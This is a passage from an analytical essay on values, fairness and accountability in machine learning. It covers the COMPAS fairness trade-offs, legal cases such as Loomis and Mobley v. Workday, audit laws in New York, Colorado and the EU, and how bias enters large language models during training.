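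Sterkenburg (2025), in *Values in Machine Learning*, objects to Longino's argument as Johnson uses it. Engineers often choose a method because they have good reason to believe something about the subject. In 1989 LeCun and colleagues built a network to read handwritten digits. They assumed that a feature worth detecting in one part of an image is probably worth detecting in other parts, and that a digit remains the same digit if it moves slightly. These assumptions go beyond the training data, but they are beliefs about images, not politics. It also doesn't follow that moral values must decide whatever the evidence leaves open, since we can't prove that the future will resemble the past from moral values any more than from evidence.

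But Sterkenburg doesn't conclude that the learning algorithm is value-free. LeCun's team measured error by squared differences because their training method couldn't work with a simple count of mistakes. This was a practical choice that the search for truth didn't require. Sterkenburg leaves open whether such conveniences belong with ethical and social values. We wouldn't ordinarily group them together, but the experiments on privacy and compression showed that purely technical choices can still change how errors are distributed across groups. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) adds that engineers' criteria are usually vague and can be made precise in radically different ways.

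*Demarcating value demarcation in ML* calls the value-free ideal in machine learning "dead and buried" and asks instead which values are legitimate. Sterkenburg's account suggests that this goes a little too far for the learning algorithm, since there are good epistemic reasons for many of the choices in it. But Rudner's argument seems to me hard to refute for a finished model that helps decide what happens to people, and Sterkenburg does not try to refute it.

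### COMPAS and the conflict between standards of fairness

The dispute over COMPAS, the risk score used in American courts, is an example of such a choice of values. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared more than 7,000 scores with records of rearrests over the following two years. Johnson recounts that COMPAS wrongly labelled black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate for white defendants. It also wrongly rated white defendants as low risk more often. COMPAS therefore failed one reasonable test of fairness, equal error rates, but it passed another. Sterkenburg notes that later work showed black and white defendants with the same score went on to reoffend at roughly the same rate.

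Johnson credits Chouldechova, and separately Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, with proof in 2016 that such tests conflict. A simple version needs four quantities, which we can work out for each group when a program flags some of its members as high risk:

- *p*, the base rate, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.
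- FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the program fails to flag.
- FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of people who don't reoffend but whom the program flags anyway.

The program correctly flags *p*(1 − FNR) of the group. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying these gives the share of the group that the program wrongly flags, and dividing by 1 − *p*, the share who don't reoffend, gives the false-positive rate:

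FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Suppose a program has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.6 and a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.4 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. Half the people in group H reoffend, and 30 per cent of those in group L do.

| | Group H | Group L |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 300 | 180 |
| People who don't reoffend | 500 | 700 |
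| Non-reoffenders flagged | 200 | 120 |
| False-positive rate | 40% | about 17% |

Flagged people reoffend at the same rate in both groups, and the program misses the same share of reoffenders in each. But people who won't reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged in group H as in group L.

The program's owner could lower group H's false-positive rate to 17 per cent by flagging fewer of its members. If the PPV stayed at 0.6, the program would miss 74 per cent of group H's reoffenders instead of 40 per cent. If better predictions for group H kept the FNR at 40 per cent, the group's PPV would rise to about 0.78, and a flag would be stronger evidence against someone in H than against someone in L. All three measures can be the same for both groups only if the base rates are equal, or in special cases such as a program that never flags anyone wrongly.

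So when base rates differ and predictions are imperfect, no program can treat the groups equally by all three measures. Leaving race out of the data doesn't avoid the conflict. This supports O'Neil against anyone who claims a risk score is neutral in every sense. But Johnson points out that the result holds for any way of making decisions, including a judge's. It therefore gives us no reason to prefer judges to programs.

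The formula also can't show that anyone built prejudice into COMPAS, because unequal false-positive rates arise in the example without any prejudice. But it doesn't show that the whole gap ProPublica found was unavoidable, since bad features or a bad label could have made the gap larger.

The formula also doesn't determine which measure to give up. That choice depends partly on how people use the score, as Watney would expect. A false positive is very harmful if a flag can keep someone in jail, but if the flag only brings an offer of help, missing someone who needs it may be worse. Johnson notes that people who want equal false-positive rates are in effect making Rudner's argument, because they think wrongly flagging black defendants does too much harm. Defenders of the scores also appeal to the risk of harm, since they expect judges without a score to be more biased.

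Finally, the formula takes the base rates as given, but ProPublica measured reoffending by rearrests, which depend on policing as well as crime. If the two groups actually reoffended at the same rate, a more accurate measure of reoffending might allow a program to meet all three standards at once.

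## Who answers for a harmful model

When base rates differ between groups, any court that uses an imperfect risk score has in effect decided which kind of fairness to give up. A defendant who disagrees with that decision may have nowhere to complain. Models are called unaccountable because of four different obstacles. The formula may be a trade secret, or it may be public but too complicated to follow. There may be no way to get a decision reconsidered. And the company that built the model, the institution that bought it and the official who acted on it may each blame the others. Removing one obstacle can leave the rest in place. Robodebt, for example, used arithmetic that was easy to check, yet it left people to disprove debts they did not owe.

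### A secret formula: State v. Loomis

In 2013 police in La Crosse, Wisconsin, linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison and mentioned that COMPAS had rated him a high risk. Loomis appealed, arguing that he could not challenge the score because Northpointe, which sold COMPAS, kept the formula secret.

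The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Loomis's appeal in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that his COMPAS risk score came from his own answers and his public criminal record, and that he could check both for mistakes. The sentencing judge had also said the sentence would have been the same without the score. But the court barred Wisconsin judges from using COMPAS to decide whether somebody goes to prison or for how long, and it required any report containing a score to warn them that the formula is secret and that some studies have questioned whether it rates too many minority offenders as high risk.

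Checking the inputs is useful, but it would have revealed only errors in the data about Loomis. He could find out whether the company had the right number of previous arrests, but not how many points an arrest added or whether it should have added any. The warnings have a similar weakness, because a judge who is told only that a score may be too high can't tell how much to correct it.

Watney's argument that secrecy stops people from gaming a model is weak for COMPAS, since nobody can change their age or erase old convictions to get a better score. The company may not have been protecting anything sophisticated, either. Dressel and Farid, who compared COMPAS with untrained people, also found that a one-line formula using only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions was about as accurate as COMPAS.

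### Questioning a model and questioning a person

Publishing the formula would be much less helpful if it had millions of weights. Even the engineers who trained such a model may be unable to say why it rejected someone. But they can run it again with one input changed. Suppose the hiring firm's model gives an applicant 0.48, below the cut-off of 0.5. If the engineers change her commute from 12 kilometres to 3 and the score rises to 0.55, they know that her commute kept her below the cut-off, even if they can't follow the calculation.

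Nobody can make a recruiter forget an applicant and judge her afresh with a shorter commute, and a recruiter who is asked for her reasons may give an honest answer that is wrong. Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein base their argument in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* on this contrast between recruiters and models. They think algorithms could make discrimination easier to detect and prove if the law requires firms to keep the training data, the objective function and the model for others to examine.

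In his newspaper column *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (2019), Sendhil Mullainathan compares the hospital study described earlier, which he co-wrote, with an experiment on hiring discrimination that he and Marianne Bertrand published in 2004. They sent almost 5,000 invented CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago, and CVs with typically white names got about 50 per cent more replies than equivalent ones with typically Black names. The experiment took months of work and some deception, and because each advertisement received only a few CVs, it couldn't establish which employers had discriminated. The hospital study required mainly statistics, and it identified one product and one faulty label. The manufacturer could start work on a replacement, whereas nobody knows how to retrain thousands of recruiters.

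This is a strong argument about what institutions could do, but it depends on access. Obermeyer's team had the tool's scores and the patients' records, which outsiders rarely get. Loomis could not have changed one answer and run COMPAS again. Without access, he could examine the model no better than he could have examined a judge's thinking, and perhaps less well, since a judge has to give reasons in open court.

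Rerunning a model also has limits as a test. Changing an applicant's recorded race has no effect if race isn't one of the inputs, even though the commute may be acting as a proxy for it. Rerunning also wouldn't have revealed that cost was a poor measure of illness. To discover that, the researchers had to compare the scores with facts about the patients' health that the tool didn't predict.

### The vendor and the employer: Mobley v. Workday

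The American company Workday sells software that employers use to manage job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and was turned down every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers.

Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) reports that Mobley argues Workday acted as the employers' "agent", not as his employer, and that Judge Rita Lin let the case go ahead in July 2024. On this theory, a firm that screens applicants for an employer can be liable for discrimination even if software does the screening. Mobley blames both biased training data and employers' biases in the design of the tools. The court has not yet had to choose between those explanations, because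 whether Workday can be sued does not depend on where in the model a bias arose.

In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join the case as a group. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that she saw a single policy behind their claims, the use of Workday's system to "score, sort, rank, or screen" them. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July 2026 Workday failed to get permission to immediately appeal a ruling that job applicants may bring such claims under federal age discrimination law.

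More than 15,000 people have now joined. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the group and to refuse wider classes that might include millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday calls itself a software vendor "that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that two companies built the three disputed features, that each customer switches them on and configures them, and that recruiters decide whom to reject. It also says that, for most of those who joined, there is no evidence that its AI features scored them.

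These are a defendant's arguments, and the court has not ruled on them. Some are reasonable. For example, the features can't have harmed an employer's applicants if the employer never switched them on. Workday also says the plaintiffs describe the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that used a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that didn't. This argument is weaker, because most people who apply for a popular job are rejected or hear nothing. Applicants to both groups of employers would report these results even if the software made older applicants' chances much worse. A better test would compare the rejection rates of older and younger applicants with and without the feature. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data Workday handed over did not include it.

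The case therefore shows how responsibility can disappear between two companies and why Kleinberg and his co-authors insist on records. A record of every score would leave little dispute about who was scored. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If Workday wins, the age claims will have to continue as individual suits (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), which few people can afford to bring over a single lost job application.

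### Equally accurate models that reject different people

Often no single model is the most accurate, so a developer may be wrong to defend a harmful model as the most accurate one available. Training usually involves some chance, such as the random order in which a learning algorithm goes through the records, and many different rules can fit the same data about equally well, which researchers call model multiplicity.

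The hiring firm had 400 good applicants from group A and 100 from group B. Suppose it could have trained either of these two models:

| | Model M | Model N |
|---|---|---|
| Good applicants from A wrongly rejected | 40 (10%) | 65 (about 16%) |
| Good applicants from B wrongly rejected | 40 (40%) | 15 (15%) |
| Poor applicants wrongly accepted | 70 | 70 |
| Total mistakes among 1,000 applicants | 150 | 150 |
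| Accuracy | 85% | 85% |

If the firm trains one model, gets M and stops, it will reject at least 25 good applicants from B whom N would have accepted, and accept at least 25 good applicants from A whom N would have rejected. The firm can't defend M as the more accurate model, because N is just as accurate. It may not have known that N existed, but it decided not to look for other models.

Differences this large occur with real records. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, studied the COMPAS data that ProPublica had published. They found a model that was only 1 per cent less accurate than the best one but gave different predictions for over 17 per cent of people. Across all the models within that margin, the choice of model affected the prediction for 44 per cent. If one of these people asked why the software rated them high risk, a truthful answer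 would be that another model, almost as accurate, would have rated them low.

American law has a use for this fact. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a practice can be illegal because of its uneven effects even if nobody intended them. In employment cases, the argument goes through three steps:

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business.
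3. The applicant can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that would serve the employer's purpose and that the employer refuses to adopt.

N is such an alternative to M, but a rejected applicant has neither the training data nor the means to find it. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) therefore argues that the companies that build and use these models should have a duty to search for fairer ones. It argues that a company that has made no reasonable effort to do so has little excuse, because equally accurate models so often exist.

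How much accuracy a company must give up for a fairer model is harder to settle. The online lender Upstart agreed to let a law firm, Relman Colfax, monitor its lending model. In its final report, in 2024, the firm described an alternative model that narrowed the approval gap for Black applicants but seemed slightly less accurate. Upstart and the firm never agreed on whether that loss was small enough to ignore.

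A search can also turn up a model that only looks fairer. Suppose the firm trains 50 models, each with a true rejection rate of 30 per cent for good applicants from B, and tests each on 100 such people. Chance alone gives the measured rates a standard deviation of about 4.6 percentage points. If the models' mistakes were independent, the lowest measured rate would probably be about 20 per cent. The firm would have to test that model on new applicants to see whether it was really fairer. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2025) make a similar point in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, and conclude that numbers alone can't define the legal duty. Courts will have to decide whether a company's search was reasonable.

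### How ORCAA audits a model

O'Neil's company, ORCAA, sells audits that check for these problems. The auditors start by asking what a system is for and whom it could fail, rather than by examining its code. They then draw up what O'Neil calls an ethical matrix. Each row is a group with something at stake, such as applicants, recruiters or the company, and each column is a concern, such as wrong rejections, privacy or cost. The auditors talk to people from these groups, then mark the cells where serious harm seems possible and decide what to measure.

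O'Neil, Sargeant and Appel (2024) describe the measuring in *Explainable Fairness in Regulatory Algorithmic Auditing*. The auditors first ask whether results differ between groups. If they do, the auditors ask whether legitimate factors explain the difference, and whether whatever remains is acceptable. Suppose that a hiring model gives these results, and that some applicants have a lorry driver's licence:

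| | Group A passed | Group B passed | B's rate divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a licence | 360 of 600 (60%) | 54 of 100 (54%) | 0.90 |
| Without a licence | 40 of 200 (20%) | 18 of 100 (18%) | 0.90 |
| Everyone | 400 of 800 (50%) | 72 of 200 (36%) | 0.72 |

American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, so the bottom row looks bad. The other two rows show that licences account for most of the gap. That is a good explanation if the job is driving lorries, though the firm should still look into the remaining tenth. If the job is answering telephones, licences explain how the gap arose but don't excuse it. The arithmetic is the same for both jobs, which is one reason O'Neil says, in her podcast discussion with Frazier, that an audit can't be a checklist.

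An audit can also give a false sense of security, as one by ORCAA shows. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, hired ORCAA to examine some of its products and announced favourable results in January 2021. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution read the report and wrote in *Independent auditors are struggling to hold AI companies accountable* (2021) that it didn't support a general claim that HireVue's assessments were unbiased. The audit covered one narrow use and left out the analysis of candidates' faces that critics had attacked. ORCAA may have done careful work on the question it was asked, but HireVue chose that question, paid for the audit and controlled who could read the report.

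### New York City's audit law

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has examined them within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and each race, as in the table above. The law sets no minimum ratio, so a tool can select one group far less often than another and still comply. It also leaves out age and disability, two of the grounds on which Mobley is suing.

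For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. The students found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because it applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An applicant who finds no report can't tell whether the employer uses no such tool, thinks its tool is exempt or is ignoring the law. Employers with bad results have the most reason to decide that they are exempt, so the published reports probably make the industry look better than it is.

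Fines can reach $1,500 a day for each violation, according to Mills, but an audit the state comptroller published in December 2025 found the city's enforcement ineffective. The city's consumer protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

### Judging a system by what it does

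Local Law 144 requires an audit of a tool's selections, but not of what employers do with them. In *Algorithmic Realism*, the data scientist Ben Green (2026) argues that many well-made systems go wrong in how people use them. He built one with the city of Memphis to help renew run-down areas, but the city lacked the money to act on it. He also worked on an algorithm meant to help prevent shootings, then saw police departments use similar systems to arrest the people at risk instead of supporting them. Both of the systems he worked on could have passed an audit of accuracy and fairness. Green wants data scientists to consider a system's effects on people throughout their work, and to stop expecting technical solutions to deep-rooted social problems.

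Amsterdam's welfare model supports his view. After the city reweighted the data, the model looked fair on old applications, and only the pilot revealed that it now wrongly flagged too many women and Dutch applicants. But judging a model by its effects is slow, requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, and may expose people to a harmful system while somebody collects the evidence. Testing beforehand is still worthwhile because it can stop the worst models before anyone uses them on people.

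Green also doubts the usual safeguard of having a human check the model's decisions. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't do the job the policies give them, because they follow bad advice and overrule good advice. A nominal human check can make things worse, because it makes the system look respectable and gives the institution a junior employee to blame.

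### Federal retreat in the United States

Mobley's case and the search for fairer models both rely on disparate impact, which the federal government is trying to abandon. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which calls the doctrine unconstitutional and tells agencies to change their rules accordingly. Baker Donelson's *Disparate Impact Liability Is Top of Mind* points out that an executive order generally doesn't change the law and that the courts will have the final say.

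The agencies have nevertheless moved quickly to drop disparate impact. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed it from its credit rules, effective 21 July 2026, although Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) notes that courts may not accept the bureau's reading of the law. The health department deleted the doctrine from its civil rights rules three days later, as LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* reports. The Federal Trade Commission has said it won't enforce the doctrine, according to American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

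For hiring, the main step was a Justice Department opinion of 9 June 2026 that found guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) unconstitutional. The guidelines could make an employer liable for unequal results whatever its intentions. In *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, the U.S. Department of Justice argues that to avoid liability, employers would have to consider race when they choose how to hire, and that the government may not push them to do so. On this view, unequal results can at most be evidence of intentional discrimination, as HR Law Watch's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* (2026) explains.

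This objection applies to the choice between models M and N, because a firm that prefers N for rejecting fewer people from B has taken group membership into account. Defenders of the search reply that N applies the same rule to everybody, and that a firm isn't favouring any applicant when it picks whichever of two equally accurate tests has fewer needless barriers. I find the reply convincing when accuracy is equal, but less so as the firm gives up more accuracy to change the mix of people it hires.

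The opinion does not amend Title VII, the employment law that contains the doctrine, or stop private or state lawsuits, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). The case against Workday continues, but the EEOC, which supported Mobley in 2024, would now be unlikely to do so. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) describes employers' awkward choice about whether to keep testing their hiring tools for unintended bias.

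The change matters especially for models because many of their harms are unintended. The health tool's makers left out race and, as far as anyone knows, did not mean to harm Black patients. Federal regulators who look only for intent would find nothing wrong with the tool.

### Colorado's law

States can still act, and Colorado has tried twice. Its first law, passed in 2024, required companies that used AI for important decisions to take steps to prevent discrimination. A federal court blocked it in April 2026, before it took effect, and the governor signed a replacement on 14 May. The new law mainly requires companies to disclose information to people (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*).

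The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) will apply to decisions made from 1 January 2027 about jobs, education, housing, credit, insurance, health care and essential public services. It has something to offer against each of the four obstacles:

| Obstacle | What the law provides | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Developers must tell buyers about a model's intended uses, known limits and kinds of training data | Nobody has to reveal a trade secret, though a company must say that it is withholding something |
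| Complexity | Within 30 days of a refusal, the person gets a plain account of the decision and the model's part in it | The law does not expressly require the reasons for the score |
| No appeal | People can have false personal data corrected and ask for a human to reconsider | Scores and predictions can't be corrected, and companies need only offer review where it is "commercially reasonable" |
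| Split responsibility | In discrimination cases, courts divide the fault between developer and user | A developer isn't liable if the user employed the model in a way it was not meant for |

The last row is the most original part. The law also generally voids contract clauses that make one company cover another's liability for its own discriminatory acts, so a powerful vendor can't shift all the risk to its customers. Using a model is no defence to a charge of discrimination. Under such a rule, Workday's argument that its customers make the decisions would affect its share of the fault, but would not necessarily clear it of liability. Both sides must also keep records for three years, which may include the version of the model they used.

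The law defines human review as review by someone who has the authority to overturn the decision, looks at the original evidence and doesn't simply default to the model's output. This answers part of Green's criticism, though a law can't ensure that reviewers think independently.

Enforcement looks weak. Only the attorney general can enforce the duties to inform people and offer review, and until 2030 companies usually get 60 days to fix a violation first. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year of this work, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. In October the attorney general's department said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, complains on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise isn't binding, while consumer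 groups including EPIC want stronger rules. The law also doesn't list criminal sentencing among the decisions it covers, so it wouldn't help a Colorado defendant in Loomis's position.

California's new rules take effect on the same day. They go further in one way, by requiring many businesses to let people either opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a human. But they apply only where a model substantially replaces human judgement. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), the rules don't cover a system if a person who understands its output reviews that output with the other evidence and has the power to change the result.

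### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is the most demanding law, but its main duties are not yet in force. It classifies models used in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement as high-risk. Makers of these models will have to examine the training data for bias, document how the system works, and design it to log events automatically and allow human oversight. Institutions that use such a system will have to follow the maker's instructions, keep the logs and appoint competent people to supervise the system.

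These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices, as National Law Review reports. The official reason for the delay is to give the standards committee time to publish detailed standards on how to comply, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the same amendment gave companies a wider legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. This should help auditors, who can't compare groups without knowing who belongs to each.

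An older European law already limits secrecy more than *Loomis* does. An Austrian phone company refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit score. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that data protection law entitled her to a clear explanation of how her data had been used to reach that result, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the customer may see.

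## Where bias enters large language models

The Austrian phone customer could ask how her data had led to a particular credit score. She would find it harder to know what to ask about a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because it has no fixed list of inputs and no single purpose. An employer can paste a CV into one and ask whether to interview the applicant, even though nobody trained the model on that employer's staff. The hiring firm in the earlier examples had one spreadsheet of training data and one team of engineers, whereas a language model learns from several kinds of data in turn, and people at two or more companies may influence its answer.

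### From web text to chatbot

Developers start with pre-training, in which a learning algorithm trains the model to predict each next word, or part of a word, in an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. The label is the word that came next, so nobody has to define a good answer, though people still choose which text to include. The result, called a base model, can continue a text fluently but may respond to a question with more questions.

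Post-training is the set of stages that turn a base model into a chatbot. The developer first trains the model on examples of instructions with suitable answers. Then raters, who may be people or other AI models, pick the better of two answers, and the developer turns their choices into a numerical reward for further training. Some later training instead rewards answers that a computer can check, such as solutions to mathematical problems. A developer may also train the model on written principles, such as Anthropic's "constitution", which describes how its model, Claude, should behave and why.

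After training, the developer can add a system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before every conversation. Customers that build products on the model usually add their own instructions.

| Stage | What shapes the model's answers | Who decides | Engineer or data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Text that millions of people wrote for other reasons | The developer selects and filters it | Mostly data |
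| Instruction examples | Sample answers | The developer's writers, or another model | Both |
| Ratings | Choices between answers | Raters who follow the developer's guidelines | Both |
| Written principles | Documents about how the model should behave | The developer, often with a model's help | Both |
| System prompt | Standing instructions | The developer | Engineer |
| Customer's instructions | For example, "You screen applicants for warehouse jobs" | The customer's staff | Somebody else's engineer |

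In the second, third and fourth rows, bias from the engineers and bias from the data overlap. The makers of the health tool chose a label from existing records, but the developer of a language model has new records made, and it writes the guidelines, hires the raters and decides which questions they see. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) adds that raters may judge by the norms of their own culture, or choose what they think their employer expects. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer an answer that supports rent control. The data would look the same whether they support it themselves, guess that the company does, or simply find that answer better written.

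### What a reward adds to a base model

Most developers first train a reward model, which predicts the raters' choices. If it gives two answers the rewards *r*₁ and *r*₂, the usual formula for the chance that a rater prefers the first is

1/(1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)).

Equal rewards mean a 50 per cent chance, and a difference of 1 means 73 per cent. The developer then adjusts the language model towards answers with high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. In the ideal case, the result for any two answers is

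log-odds after = log-odds before + β(*r*₁ − *r*₂),

where β sets how strongly the reward counts.

For example, suppose a base model continues a story about a nurse with "she" 90 per cent of the time and "he" 10 per cent, which is odds of 9 to 1. If the raters don't care which pronoun appears, the two rewards are equal, so the odds stay at 9 to 1 and the stereotype remains. To make the pronouns equally likely, training would have to raise the log-odds of "he" by ln 9, or about 2.2. Raising them by 3 would reverse the imbalance, and the model would write "he" about 69 per cent of the time.

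In this formula, the contributions of pre-training and the reward add up. But the reward model isn't independent of pre-training, because developers build it from a language model too. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten reward models based on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each model scored every possible one-word answer to 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, and the Gemma-based ones to words about relationships. The difference was medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. One developer had trained a reward model of each kind on the same ratings. The top answer was "Freedom" for the Llama-based model and "Love" for the Gemma-based one.

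The researchers then trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using identical ratings and settings. The gap between the two narrowed during training, but mitigating it took roughly 100,000 comparisons. Even that many did not close the gap between either model and a third family, Alibaba's Qwen. A preference for "freedom" over "love" harms nobody, but the experiment shows that a reward model's preferences reflect more than what the raters wanted.

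### Before and after post-training

Researchers can look for the stage at which a bias arises by comparing a base model with the chatbot made from it. Bladon and Bent (2026) did this in *It's the Humans, Not the Data* for seven pairs of models from seven developers in the United States, France and China. They described incidents between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and asked the models which country had acted more justifiably and, separately, which had acted less justifiably. A model that really favours one country should name it in answer to the first question and the other country to the second. The main results use the 31 of the 79 scenarios in which answers usually switched this way.

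The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral on China, with log-odds of −0.15. The chat version scored +2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. Between the base and chat versions, all three Western models moved against China and three of the four Chinese models moved towards it, as one might expect from where their makers are based.

However, only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China, and six out of seven shifts in the same direction could be luck. A test that counts only the direction of each shift gives a *p*-value of 0.125, though one that also includes its size gives 0.032. Bladon and Bent also accept that the base models may have leanings that these questions don't reveal. The title contrasts humans with data, but post-training consists largely of data that humans commissioned. The study traces this bias to a stage of training but doesn't show that anyone at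 Alibaba wanted it.

Stereotypes seem to arise earlier, during pre-training. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined more than 780 versions of models saved at different points in training. They used pairs of sentences, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" instead, and counted how often a model gave the stereotype the higher probability. In one small open model, OLMo 2 1B, most of the bias appeared in the first 7 per cent of pre-training, and overall bias scores then stayed fairly stable through post-training. The model tended to favour a stereotype more strongly if the words in it often occurred together in the training text.

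These results conflict less than they seem to. Bladon and Bent asked for a verdict, while Yahia and colleagues compared the probabilities of sentences without asking the model to endorse either one. Post-training could change what a chatbot will say about Italians and still leave the old associations largely intact. The training text may also repeat the same stereotypes but conflict about who is right in a border dispute, which would leave a base model roughly neutral on the dispute.

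Research on political bias supports a mixed picture. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, found that the data for both stages leaned left in the open models they studied. The stances in the data correlated strongly with the models' own, and this was already true of most base models. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* reports that chatbots often lean further left than their base models, but warns that base models' rambling answers may hide some of their bias. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) distinguishes "deep" bias, which stays near its pre-training level, from "shallow" bias, which later stages add. By its measure, the total share of bias rose from 35.8 per cent after the instruction examples to 46.2 per cent after training on preferences and 51.5 per cent after training on checkable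 answers.

Yahia and colleagues also compared 25 models that differed only in their pre-training text. Leaving out text from the discussion site Reddit brought the gender scores closer to neutral on two tests, but moved the race scores in opposite directions. On one test, models trained on one of two text collections chose the stereotype 61.0 or 61.9 per cent of the time, depending on the collection. A model trained on a mixture of the two chose it 63.5 per cent of the time, which is more than an average of the two rates would predict.

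Ten other models were trained with the same data and settings and differed only in the random numbers used in training. Their overall scores on one test varied by about 4 percentage points, but their scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19. Some of this spread probably comes from the test having few sentences about appearance. But the engineer, the algorithm and the data were the same for all ten models, so chance must be part of the explanation.

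### Swapping the names on CVs

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) adapted Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment with invented CVs to test 14 language models instead of employers. For each model, they made 24,024 pairs of applications to real job advertisements, identical except that one had a typically white name and the other a typically Black one. The model had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether it would offer the applicant a telephone interview.

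The only model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points. That is slightly more than the 1.6 points in a field experiment at 108 large American firms. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names and four showed no clear gap. These are some of the results for race and sex, with a plus sign where the model favoured white or male names:

| Model | White minus Black (points) | Men minus women (points) |
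|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 (no clear gap) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 (no clear gap) | +0.11 (no clear gap) |

The largest racial gap in favour of Black names was 3.01 points, for Llama-3.1-8B. The model gave the two applicants different answers in 3,643 pairs (15 per cent), favouring the Black name in about 2,180 and the white name in about 1,460. The gap reflects only the difference between these two counts, so it would have been zero if they had been equal, even though thousands of decisions would still have depended on a name.

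Gao and colleagues think changes in post-training caused the reversal. This is plausible, but they tested no base models and only one model from 2023, and developers also changed their pre-training data between generations. An experiment by Wang and colleagues (2026), cited in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (Weeber, Hinz and colleagues, 2026), provides better evidence. The chatbots favoured women and Black applicants and disadvantaged people with disabilities, and these effects were much weaker in base models.

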